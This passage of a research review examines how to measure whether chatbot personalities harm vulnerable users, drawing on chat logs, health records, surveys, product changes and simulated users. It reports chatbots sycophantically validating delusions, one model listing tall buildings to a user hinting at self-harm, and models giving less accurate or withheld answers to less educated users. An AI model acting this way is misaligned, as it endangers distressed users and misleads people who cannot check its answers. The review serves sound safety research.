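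Chat logs don't establish that companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may look for companions. Two of the six items in the well-being measure concern loneliness and social support, so the measure partly overlaps with people's reason for looking. The researchers found no evidence that the link between companionship and well-being depended on the size of a person's social network. But only about 133 people gave companionship as their main purpose, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference between isolated users and others.

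### What a log leaves out

Suppose a woman tells a flattering chatbot every night for a year that her colleagues are plotting against her, and her messages become more and more frightened. Researchers could see from her log that the chatbot agreed with her and that she got worse afterwards, but not whether a more honest chatbot would have calmed her or whether she would have left it for one that agreed. To learn that, they need a comparison, such as a randomised trial or, with more assumptions, a product change that reaches some users before others.

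Researchers may not be able to identify a chatbot's personality from the log. Character.AI users create their own characters, and the conversations studied in *When Chatbots Accommodate* did not include the settings that users or the platform had chosen. A chatbot that seems possessive might be following its user's instructions. Moore and colleagues could not identify the underlying model for about half of their participants.

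Chat logs also leave out most of a user's life outside the chat. The frightened woman may have stopped taking her medication in March, or her colleagues may really be trying to get her fired. Users may have friends they never mention, or invent a busy social life. Sharma and colleagues could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They consider their estimates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what went wrong.

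Diagnosis and literacy are particularly hard to infer from chat logs. A person can write "I'm so bipolar today" without having bipolar disorder, and many people with psychosis never mention a diagnosis. Spelling mistakes may come from poor literacy, a second language or a small keyboard. The studies by Phang and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues covered only conversations in English, so they could not examine users who chat in other languages.

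Among the three groups of most concern, chat logs are most informative about distressed people who put their distress into words, and least informative about weak readers. For example, a retired builder who reads slowly might ask whether he can take a cold remedy with his blood-pressure tablets, get a confident but wrong "yes", and reply "thanks". Nothing in this exchange suggests distress, attachment or delusion. A classifier with the right medical knowledge might detect the error, but the log wouldn't show that he had no way of checking the answer or that he fell ill the next day.

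Chat logs also don't show what happens to people who stop using a chatbot, and a trial of current users would leave them out too. A user who stops sending messages may have recovered, switched to a competitor, gone into hospital or died.

### Consent, crises and control of access

People who donate their logs can consent to a particular study. Asking every user for consent would be impractical when a company analyzes 1.5 million conversations, so Anthropic and OpenAI relied on automation to protect privacy. This reduces the chance that an employee reads something private, but some users may object to any analysis of their worst moments. Letting users opt out would respect that objection, but it would make the data less representative if distressed people opted out more often.

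Even a willing donor can't consent for everyone in the log. A man who donates conversations about his divorce, for example, also discloses private details about his wife. Moore and colleagues received some logs from users' relatives. When a user has died, relatives may be the only people who can explain what happened, but the user had no say in the donation. The researchers replaced names, phone numbers and other identifiers, and will not release the logs in full. Withholding them is sensible because some participants had already told their stories to the press, and a reader could recognise them from the events alone.

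A person reading a log may discover that someone is in danger. If a donor uploads messages from last night that describe a suicide plan, the researcher has a strong moral reason to contact the donor. The danger may have passed if the messages are two years old, but checking still takes little effort. Researchers should therefore tell donors in advance whether anyone will read the logs promptly, and ask for a way to reach them.

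A problem with automated analysis is that a company can count thousands of people in crisis without anyone learning who they are. Companies could monitor conversations as they happen and act on warning signs. Moore and colleagues note OpenAI's August 2025 announcement that it would pass some conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. They suggest that crisis workers could also review flagged chats and join them.

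False alarms limit how widely companies could use human review. If a company applied the classifier from the worked example to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would flag about 13.6 million people a week, and 12 million of them would not be planning suicide. No team could review that many chats, and users who learned that strangers might read their conversations could stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Human review is feasible only if the classifier is much more accurate or the company restricts it to the most explicit threats, and that restriction would miss people who only hint at their plans.

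Companies also decide which questions anyone can study with their logs. OpenAI employees led the ChatGPT analysis, and Anthropic employees led the Claude study. Both teams published their classifier instructions, so others can test the method on different conversations but can't check the original results. The published results do include bad news. Sharma and colleagues reported that potentially harmful conversations had become more common in users' feedback during 2025, though they couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the people giving feedback had changed. But a company can decline to study a question or to publish the answer, and outsiders can't tell what it left out.

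Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to publish safety results whatever they find. Borderline cases would be especially useful because researchers could compare people who became deluded with people who had similar conversations and did not. Where sharing the text is too risky, outside researchers could write the analysis, have the company run it and receive only the totals. They would also need an independent check of a small sample, with those users' consent, to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

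## What can surveys over time, health records and product changes add?

Chat logs show what a chatbot wrote to a troubled user, but rarely how that user's life went afterwards. Researchers can follow people's lives by surveying them repeatedly, and health records include patients too ill to fill in a survey. When a company changes its product, many people get a different chatbot personality at once. None of these sources requires researchers to give anyone a worse chatbot. So far they have produced suggestive findings about chatbot use in general, but very little about how any particular personality affects people at risk.

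### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. They asked participants how isolated they had felt in the past four months and how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people reported some social use. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase.

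Neither Hedrih nor the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* gives the size of these effects, so they could be too small to notice in daily life. Folk and Dunn also measured social connection, which is broader. People with less social connection later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a further loss of connection. Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable trait. That is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory.

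To separate the two directions, researchers can fit a pair of equations, known as a cross-lagged panel model:

isolation in July = a × isolation in March + b × chatbot use in March

chatbot use in July = c × chatbot use in March + d × isolation in March

b measures whether chatbot use predicts later isolation among people who were equally isolated in March, and d measures whether isolation predicts later chatbot use among people who used chatbots equally in March. A stricter version also removes stable differences between people by comparing each person with their own average. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this version to four surveys of 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98. More social internet use predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (β = −0.07), but loneliness did not predict later internet use.

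Even the stricter version can be wrong if something unmeasured changes between surveys. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 become depressed in March but don't feel isolated yet. Half of them start talking to a chatbot at night, as do a tenth of the other 900. By July, depression has made the 100 people 10 points more isolated, and the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. Of the 140 people who chat more, 36% are depressed, compared with 6% of the rest. The people who chat more will be about 3 points more isolated on average, and this difference will appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house or breaking up, but depression often begins without such an event.

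Imprecise questionnaires can also make a chatbot look more harmful than it is. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the OpenAI and MIT trial, gives the hypothetical example of a man whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most people. If he also chatted a lot, an analysis of final scores could make the chatbot look harmful even though he got better while using it. Adjusting for starting scores reduces this error but can't remove it completely if the first questionnaire measured loneliness badly.

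Other studies don't clearly agree with Folk and Dunn. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more socially anxious, and anxious students were later lonelier. But in the same model, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived support was associated with a loneliness score about 0.9 points lower at the next survey. Dunn also worked on a randomised trial in which students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which is a poor result but not evidence that it made anyone lonelier.

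The Association for Psychological Science says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Folk and Dunn's survey probably could not settle this. If 28% of their participants used chatbots socially, that is about 600 people, and the loneliest tenth of them would number only 60. Many of those 60 would have missed at least one of the survey's four rounds, since only 979 participants completed them all. The questions also covered how often people used chatbots, not how the chatbots behaved. If someone switched from a blunt chatbot to a flattering one and used it equally often, their answers would not show the change.

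### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a search for chatbot-related harm in the notes of a public psychiatric service. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, carried it out with his colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. The service covers a region of about 1.4 million people, and its staff wrote over ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings they got from ChatGPT.

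The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these cases. Six involved suicidal thoughts or questions about methods of self-injury, and five involved patients with eating disorders who used a chatbot to fixate on calories. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

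The health records of these 54,000 patients are better evidence than news stories, because clinicians wrote the notes as part of ordinary care and had no incentive to sensationalize them. The records also cover people in the middle of a psychotic episode, whom almost every trial leaves out. The cases show which kinds of harm deserve study, but not how common harm is, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots.

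The right denominator is the number of patients who used chatbots. Dividing 38 by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, but that counts patients who never opened a chatbot as if they had used one safely. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, but staff are more likely to write about a chatbot when something has gone wrong.

| Share of patients who used chatbots | Rate if the notes caught every case | Rate if the notes caught one case in ten |
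|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 1.4% |

The highest rate in this invented table is 50 times the lowest, and all four rates are consistent with the 38 cases. The true rate could also be lower than any of them, because some of these patients might have deteriorated anyway. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several influences and not the main cause.

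Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that many were missed, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. But that also makes it hard to interpret the rise in harmful cases that his group found over time, which he attributes partly to growing awareness among staff. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* reports that monthly views of an earlier article in which he warned about chatbots and delusions rose from about 100 to over 1,300 between May and June 2025, during a surge of news coverage. Doctors who read that coverage might have started asking patients about chatbots.

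Hospitals could supply the missing number by asking every new patient which chatbots they use, how often and what for. Researchers could then compare relapses among users and non-users who were equally ill at the start. Unmeasured causes could still bias the comparison, but it would produce a rate, which the present searches can't.

### The flattering update and the end of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old model. After protests, it restored access for paying users. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to the chronology in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

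These events changed the personality of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and its replacement, GPT-5, in ChatGPT's own interface. It found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and disagreed more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. Users complained that the newer models were "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says its researchers knew of no earlier published study that had measured whether such complaints were accurate.

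Companion apps have also changed abruptly. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This restriction removed the companion rather than changing its personality, so it could show how access affects users but not how a personality does.

### Comparing people who lost a chatbot with people who did not

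Simply comparing users before and after a change is unreliable, because other things change as well. Loneliness might fall between February and May because of the weather. Researchers can deal with this by subtracting the change among similar people whose chatbot stayed the same, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among affected users) − (change among unaffected users)

The retirement of GPT-4o offers a possible comparison. Paying users who still relied on it in February 2026 lost access, while people who had already moved to GPT-5 were unaffected. Suppose that over the next three months, loneliness scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fall from 70 to 66 among lonely GPT-4o users and from 68 to 67 among lonely GPT-5 users. The estimated effect of losing GPT-4o is −4 − (−1) = −3, a 3-point reduction in loneliness. If the same calculation gives zero for people with plenty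 of company, GPT-4o was apparently worse for lonely people in particular.

That conclusion assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o. People who paid to keep an old model were probably more attached to it than the average user, and may have been having a harder winter. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel in earlier months, but only if someone surveyed both groups then, before OpenAI announced the change.

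The comparison group must also remain unaffected. A teenager who gave Character.AI a false age would keep his companion, but a researcher would count him among those who lost it. A GPT-4o user might switch to a competitor's flattering chatbot within a day. In both cases, the estimate would probably understate the effect of losing the chatbot.

Even a correct estimate of a product change's effect might not measure the effect of personality, because a new model differs in ability as well as manner. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who mourned the old model as a friend and another who complained that the new one struggled with reasoning. A model can also change after its release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared API tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025 and found that its behaviour had reversed, while GPT-4o's had stayed about the same. Losing access to a chatbot can also hurt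 users in itself. Some of the young people in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) experienced age restrictions as losing a way to cope.

The sycophantic update of April 2025 comes closest on this list to a change in personality alone, but it is the hardest to study because it lasted only days. A survey that asks about the past four months could not separate those days from the rest of the period. OpenAI is best placed to study such updates, because it could release the next one to randomly chosen users first and survey those who agreed to take part.

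### What researchers have done with such changes

No published study appears to have used GPT-4o's update or retirement to estimate effects on the mental health of at-risk users. The closest attempt concerns the companion app Replika. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances began replying, "let's change the subject".

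*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% (63 of 9,721). To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers also looked at the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023 than in 2022, and by 15 points more than it did around a different Replika update.

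These comparisons make it very likely that the removal upset people on the forums, but they don't show how many users became ill. Posts per day quadrupled, so many of the people who wrote afterwards may have been silent before, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. This part also measures the pain of sudden rejection, not whether the earlier, more affectionate Replika had been good or bad for its users.

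A follow-up experiment asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated how much they expected to mourn at about 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion reduced the rating to 39. The result supports letting participants switch back in a trial that makes a companion less flattering, although people may predict their own grief badly.

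*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to people who started using Replika. The researchers examined what 3,451 Reddit users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about ordinary chatbots, about voice assistants, or about neither. The researchers matched users on their activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. Afterwards, Replika users' language contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than that of the comparison groups.

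Matching makes this stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but people choose when to download a companion. A man whose wife leaves him in May may install Replika in June and write about loneliness all summer. His posts from the previous year would look like anyone else's, so matching would not reveal the problem. He has also joined a forum where people discuss loneliness, which gives him a reason to mention it. A change the company makes for everyone avoids the timing problem, because users don't choose its date.

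Studies of GPT-4o have dealt more with public opinion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend changes level or slope at a known date, to follow the mood and topics of a forum for people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 protest posts for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that the posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days. The posts show that some people cared deeply about the model, but they are poor evidence of how ordinary users fared, especially isolated users who never post.

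### Reaching people who read poorly

Health records are the most promising of the three sources for people with low literacy. Staff write them, so patients don't have to read or write anything to be included. But the Danish search covered psychiatric notes, and a retired builder who trusts a chatbot's confident error about his tablets would turn up in an emergency department, where the notes might record a drug reaction without mentioning the chatbot. Staff would have to ask where he got the advice, and researchers would need some measure of how well he reads, or at least of his schooling.

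Repeated surveys could reach him too if interviewers telephoned or visited a random sample of the population. An interviewer could ask whether he had followed a chatbot's advice about medicines since the last interview and what had happened. These interviews cost far more than an online questionnaire.

Product changes affect every user, including weak readers, but the studies so far measured the results in posts on Reddit and X, where people who find writing difficult are unlikely to post. To learn whether a less overconfident chatbot had helped the builder, researchers would have to combine the date of the change with health records or spoken interviews.

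## Can simulated users stand in for vulnerable people?

Surveys, health records and product changes can reveal harm only after a chatbot has reached real users. Researchers can use simulated users, played by language models, to test a chatbot before its release, as often as they like, without putting anyone at risk. These simulations, like Dohnány and colleagues' test with paranoid users, are much better evidence of how a chatbot behaves than of what would happen to a real person. Researchers can't do much about this limitation without data from the people they are trying to simulate.

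### How a simulation works

Researchers begin by writing a profile, such as this invented one:

> Martin is 68 and lives alone. His wife died in March. He has begun to think she sends him messages through the chatbot's choice of words. He writes short, polite messages and never calls himself ill. If the chatbot agrees with him, he becomes more certain. If it disagrees, he drops the idea for a message or two and then returns to it.

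A language model receives this profile and writes Martin's first message. The chatbot under test replies without seeing the profile, and the two alternate, typically for 10 to 20 rounds. Another language model, the judge, then scores the transcript, and clinicians may check a sample. A simple rule would give a reply 0 points if it questions Martin's belief, 2 if it confirms the belief, and 1 if it does neither. A chatbot whose ten replies earned three 0s, three 1s and four 2s would average 1.1.

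That score describes what the chatbot wrote, whereas Martin's growing certainty comes from the profile the researchers gave him. If they reported that flattery had deepened his delusion, they would be reporting their own assumption. Leaving his reactions out of the profile wouldn't help much, because the model playing Martin would then make them up, and nobody would know whether real widowers react that way.

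### Tests with deluded users

In some tests, the user's messages are written in advance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chatbots on the same 16 scripts, each with 12 messages written by a clinician. In each script, a user drifts from loneliness or curiosity into a delusion and then towards a dangerous act. Half the scripts state the delusion and the dangerous intention openly, and the other half only hint at them. In one of the hinting scripts, a user who believed that a humming sound was a signal said he needed "a much higher perspective" and asked about tall buildings open to the public, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave him a list.

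A judge model scored the replies on a scale like Martin's. Au Yeung and colleagues report an average of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.88, which together imply that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 35% validated it and 22% did neither. Chatbots therefore challenged delusions more often than they validated them, although Au Yeung and colleagues interpret the average as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them. Validating delusions a third of the time is still alarming. The chatbots did worse when the user only hinted, averaging 1.07 compared with 0.76 for the open scripts, and they suggested getting help about half as often.

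Scripts make comparisons fair because every chatbot gets the same messages, but the scripted user can't react to the replies. A chatbot might respond so well in the sixth round that a real person would phone his sister, but the scripted user will still say in the seventh that only the chatbot understands him.

In *Spiral-Bench* (2025), the AI researcher Sam Paech instead used a language model, Kimi-K2, to play a trusting, highly suggestible "seeker" in live conversations with chatbots. A judge model records protective behaviour, such as pushing back, and risky behaviour, such as excessive praise or claims to be conscious. Each chatbot has 30 conversations of 20 turns, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

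A chatbot's score can depend heavily on who the simulated user is. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the study's own deluded characters. Scores can also depend on how researchers access the chatbot. Most automated tests use the API, a direct connection meant for software developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with the ChatGPT interface that ordinary people use in 56 simulated conversations and found widely different results.

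### Tests built from real cases

Some researchers base their simulated users on documented cases of harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) draws on an inventory of 40 sources about real cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 rewrote each case for 24 combinations of age, gender and income, with five versions of each, which produced 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. The researchers sent the messages to four chatbots, and GPT-5-mini judged that 37% of the replies it classified made the situation worse and 53% improved it.

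The 37% is based on a language model's ratings of which replies make harm more likely, since the users were simulated and could not be harmed. The judge also read a description of each scenario that included the expected bad outcome, but not the earlier conversation. Knowing the expected outcome can make an innocent reply look reckless. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and the messages and was also one of the four chatbots tested, and a smaller model from the same family rated the replies. GPT-5 came first by a wide margin, with 87% of its replies rated helpful on average. It may well be the safest of the four, but this design can't rule out bias in its favour.

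All the evidence about real users also comes from 18 cases, so the number of scenarios overstates how much evidence there is. Rewriting a case about a 35-year-old man as one about an old woman adds GPT-5's portrayal of old women, but no information about how they behave.

### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of users. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as support for a belief or help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

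The chatbots behaved worst towards users with psychosis or mania, and tended to get worse as a conversation went on. They did better with a psychologically healthy user who made the same kinds of request. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a chatbot's first clearly concerning reply with a safer one. Scores over the next five turns were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. A fixed script could not have shown this fully, because the simulated user's later messages also changed.

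The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often a typical depressed person gets a bad reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their findings a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover everything that might go wrong with real patients. That is a reasonable claim about the kinds of failure but not about their frequency, which could be lower among users who aren't trying to cause one.

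The scores also depended on which models played the user and the judge. When Claude models played both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, scoring 1.02 on a scale where 1 is safest. When GPT-5 played both, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still better than the runner-up's 3.0 in the main test. In a separate check, judge models rated their own text as less concerning than other judges did.

### When people play the user

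People can also play the vulnerable user. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that this takes a lot of labour and that human testers may all settle on the same stereotyped tactics. But trained people can notice failures that an automatic judge might miss. In a Brown University study by Iftikhar and colleagues, trained peer counsellors chatted with language models acting as counsellors. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that the models systematically broke professional guidelines on managing risk, confidentiality and referral.

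Training helps people judge a chatbot's behaviour, but it also makes their own reactions a poor guide to how the chatbot affects vulnerable users. A counsellor who recognises a manipulative reply is unlikely to be taken in by it. The reactions of an adult posing as a lonely teenager are also a poor guide, because she can close the laptop and go home to her family.

People may play patients more convincingly than language models do. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses data from a study in which university students filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some had been injured, and 39 uninjured students were told to fake an injury to get a discount on their tuition. Real patients rarely have every symptom, and the fakers seemed to allow for this. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score, which was not clearly different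 from the injured students' rate. When 17 language models played an injured student, none answered "not at all" more than 0.37 times as often. The comparison covers only one questionnaire, so it doesn't show that people play patients better in long conversations.

### Simulating someone who reads poorly

A simple way to test for unequal treatment is to ask a chatbot the same question several times, changing only the description of the person asking. For example, a tester might ask whether a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets, first as a graduate and then as a retired builder who left school at 15. If the builder gets less accurate answers, and chance variation doesn't explain the difference, the description must be the cause. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested did somewhat worse for users with less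 education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

This is some of the most useful evidence simulation can provide, because we can judge whether the answer about the tablets is right without assuming anything about how the user reacts. But the models are more than two years old, and current ones may treat users more or less equally.

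In a test by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, by contrast, the odds of a helpful reply were 29% higher for low-income users than for high-income ones. The two results could both be true, because income isn't the same as literacy, and responding well to a crisis isn't the same as getting a fact right. The income result is also less reliable, because GPT-5 wrote different messages for the two income groups and may have made the low-income users' crises easier to recognise.

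A real builder is unlikely to mention his schooling to a chatbot. The chatbot could only guess at it from his spelling or phrasing, so tests that state a user's education may overstate the problem. Researchers could have a language model play the builder instead. *DischargeBench* (2026) does something similar for chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, using simulated patients with different levels of education and health literacy. However, a language model playing a poor reader can still read a 600-word answer fluently, so it has to simulate any misunderstanding. A real builder might miss the word "not" in a long sentence or give up before the warning at the end, and researchers would have to know about such mistakes before they could tell a model to make them.

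Simulations may also be less accurate for people who don't speak standard English. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. The simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

### The Oxford comparison

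The best-known comparison of real and simulated users comes from an Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes how nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, for instance whether to go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

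Participants who used chatbots made no better medical decisions than the control group, even though the same models did well on standard medical tests. They often didn't know what information to give the chatbot. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and people found it hard to tell their good advice from their bad. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the researchers' conclusion that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict these difficulties.

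One plausible reason is that a simulated patient's instructions list its symptoms, and it tends to report them. A person with a headache might not mention a stiff neck because he doesn't know that it matters. If so, a simulation would overestimate how well the chatbot helps real patients, and the error would probably be largest for people who struggle to describe their symptoms in writing.

The Oxford participants, though, were healthy people acting out a scenario someone else had written, so the trial compared language models playing patients with people doing the same. Most had no medical training, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Someone with a real headache would know more about how it feels, but might be too frightened to think clearly. The trial also measured medical decisions, so it provides only indirect evidence about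 simulated users who are lonely or deluded.

### Too helpful and too quick to recover

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why simulated users mislead. It compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users on 165 practical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real people, so AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation overestimated performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so researchers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

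Simulated mental health patients tend to get better too fast. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play depressed patients talking to a chatbot counsellor. In the human conversations used for comparison, more than 40% of patients' messages were still stuck on the problem throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients had mostly moved past that stage by about the third turn, and their messages soon became more positive. They also wrote much longer messages than the human patients.

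If a simulated patient recovers regardless of what the chatbot does, a useless chatbot will appear to help. The seeker in Spiral-Bench could make a chatbot look worse than it is, because the seeker is more suggestible than most people. Without knowing how real vulnerable users behave, researchers can't tell which way a given simulation is wrong, or by how much.

### The same patient many times over

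Simulated patients also differ from one another too little. *The Average Patient* examined this with questionnaires, including one that scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Suppose Anna has six symptoms nearly every day, which scores 3 for each, and none of the other three. Her total is 18. Ben has the three symptoms Anna lacks and three of her six, all nearly every day, so his total is also 18. Their scores differ by 3 points on each of six symptoms, or 18 points altogether. If two simulated patients score 2 on every symptom, their totals are also 18, but the difference between them is zero.

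The simulated patients were much closer to the second pair. Across 17 models and several questionnaires, they varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same totals. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They also reported more severe depression than they were told to have. Models told they were "mildly" depressed had a median total of 12, which is moderate depression on this scale, and those told "moderately" had a median of 17, which is moderately severe.

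Harm may be concentrated in unusual people. A man who feels utterly hopeless but sleeps well and goes to work might show few of the signs a chatbot has learned to respond to. A simulation of "severe depression" might leave him out by producing hundreds of patients who each have every symptom.

Better instructions help only to a point. *The Average Patient* measures variety as entropy, the amount of information needed to specify an answer, and proves that

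variety of simulated answers ≤ information from the profile + randomness in individual answers

A profile that gives only one of four severity levels can distinguish at most four kinds of patient. Adding randomness makes the answers more varied, but when the researchers added enough to match the variation among real people, the symptoms no longer occurred together as they do in real patients. Useful variety therefore has to come from the profiles. When the researchers had a model put real people's symptom profiles into words, the simulated interviews regained half to two thirds of the missing variation.

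### Why validation is circular

To simulate 400 lonely people, researchers need 400 realistic descriptions of lonely people. To check the simulation, they need to know how lonely people talk to chatbots and react to the replies. Only lonely people can supply this information, but researchers turn to simulation because lonely people are hard to recruit or because ethics boards are reluctant to expose them to a flattering chatbot.

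The usual checks test whether simulated messages are plausible, which is easier than testing whether simulated users react as real people would. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors, recruited through Prolific, whether they could imagine a real person sending the simulated messages, and the average rating was 4.15 out of 5. None of the doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Even psychiatrists would have been judging plausibility, and a simulated user can send a series of plausible messages and still react in ways no real person would.

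For *TherapyGym* (2026), a human annotator read 40 simulated conversations and matched each one to the correct profile from a set of ten. This shows that the model followed its instructions, but the profiles themselves could be unrealistic. Hoang and colleagues compared simulated patients with human conversations, but because of privacy rules and ethical constraints, these came from crowdworkers and actors, so some of the people in the comparison were pretending to be depressed.

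Validating simulated users can still be useful, even though it requires an expensive study of the vulnerable people they are meant to replace. Researchers could study 200 lonely people, with consent and supervision, then use the results to build simulated users and test dozens of later chatbots on them. They would have to repeat the human study from time to time, since people may react differently to new chatbots or become harder to impress.

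### Checking simulations against donated logs

Donated chat logs offer a cheaper partial check, because the users in them are real. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used logs from 18 users who had reported psychological harm. They gave newer models the real conversation up to a certain message and asked for the next reply. A judge scored that reply, and the researchers then moved on to the next message in the original log.

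GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. This gap exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had chosen the conversations for their harmful content. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. Replies also got worse with longer histories. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model was given 350 more of the earlier messages. Simulations of 10 or 20 turns may therefore miss much of the danger to people who have been talking to a chatbot for months.

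Researchers can replay logs of real conversations instead of inventing a user, but this works for only one reply at a time. If the new model tells a user to call her doctor, her next message in the log still responds to the old chatbot's flattery, so researchers can't learn whether she would have called.

Researchers could also use the logs to test simulated users directly, which Moore and colleagues did not do. They could write a profile from the first half of a donated conversation and have a model play that person through the second half, giving it the replies that the original chatbot wrote. They could then check whether the simulated messages are similar in length to the real ones, change the subject as often and return to the delusion as quickly, and whether the simulated users differ from one another as much as the donors did. Simulated users that failed these tests would be a poor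 choice for testing chatbots.

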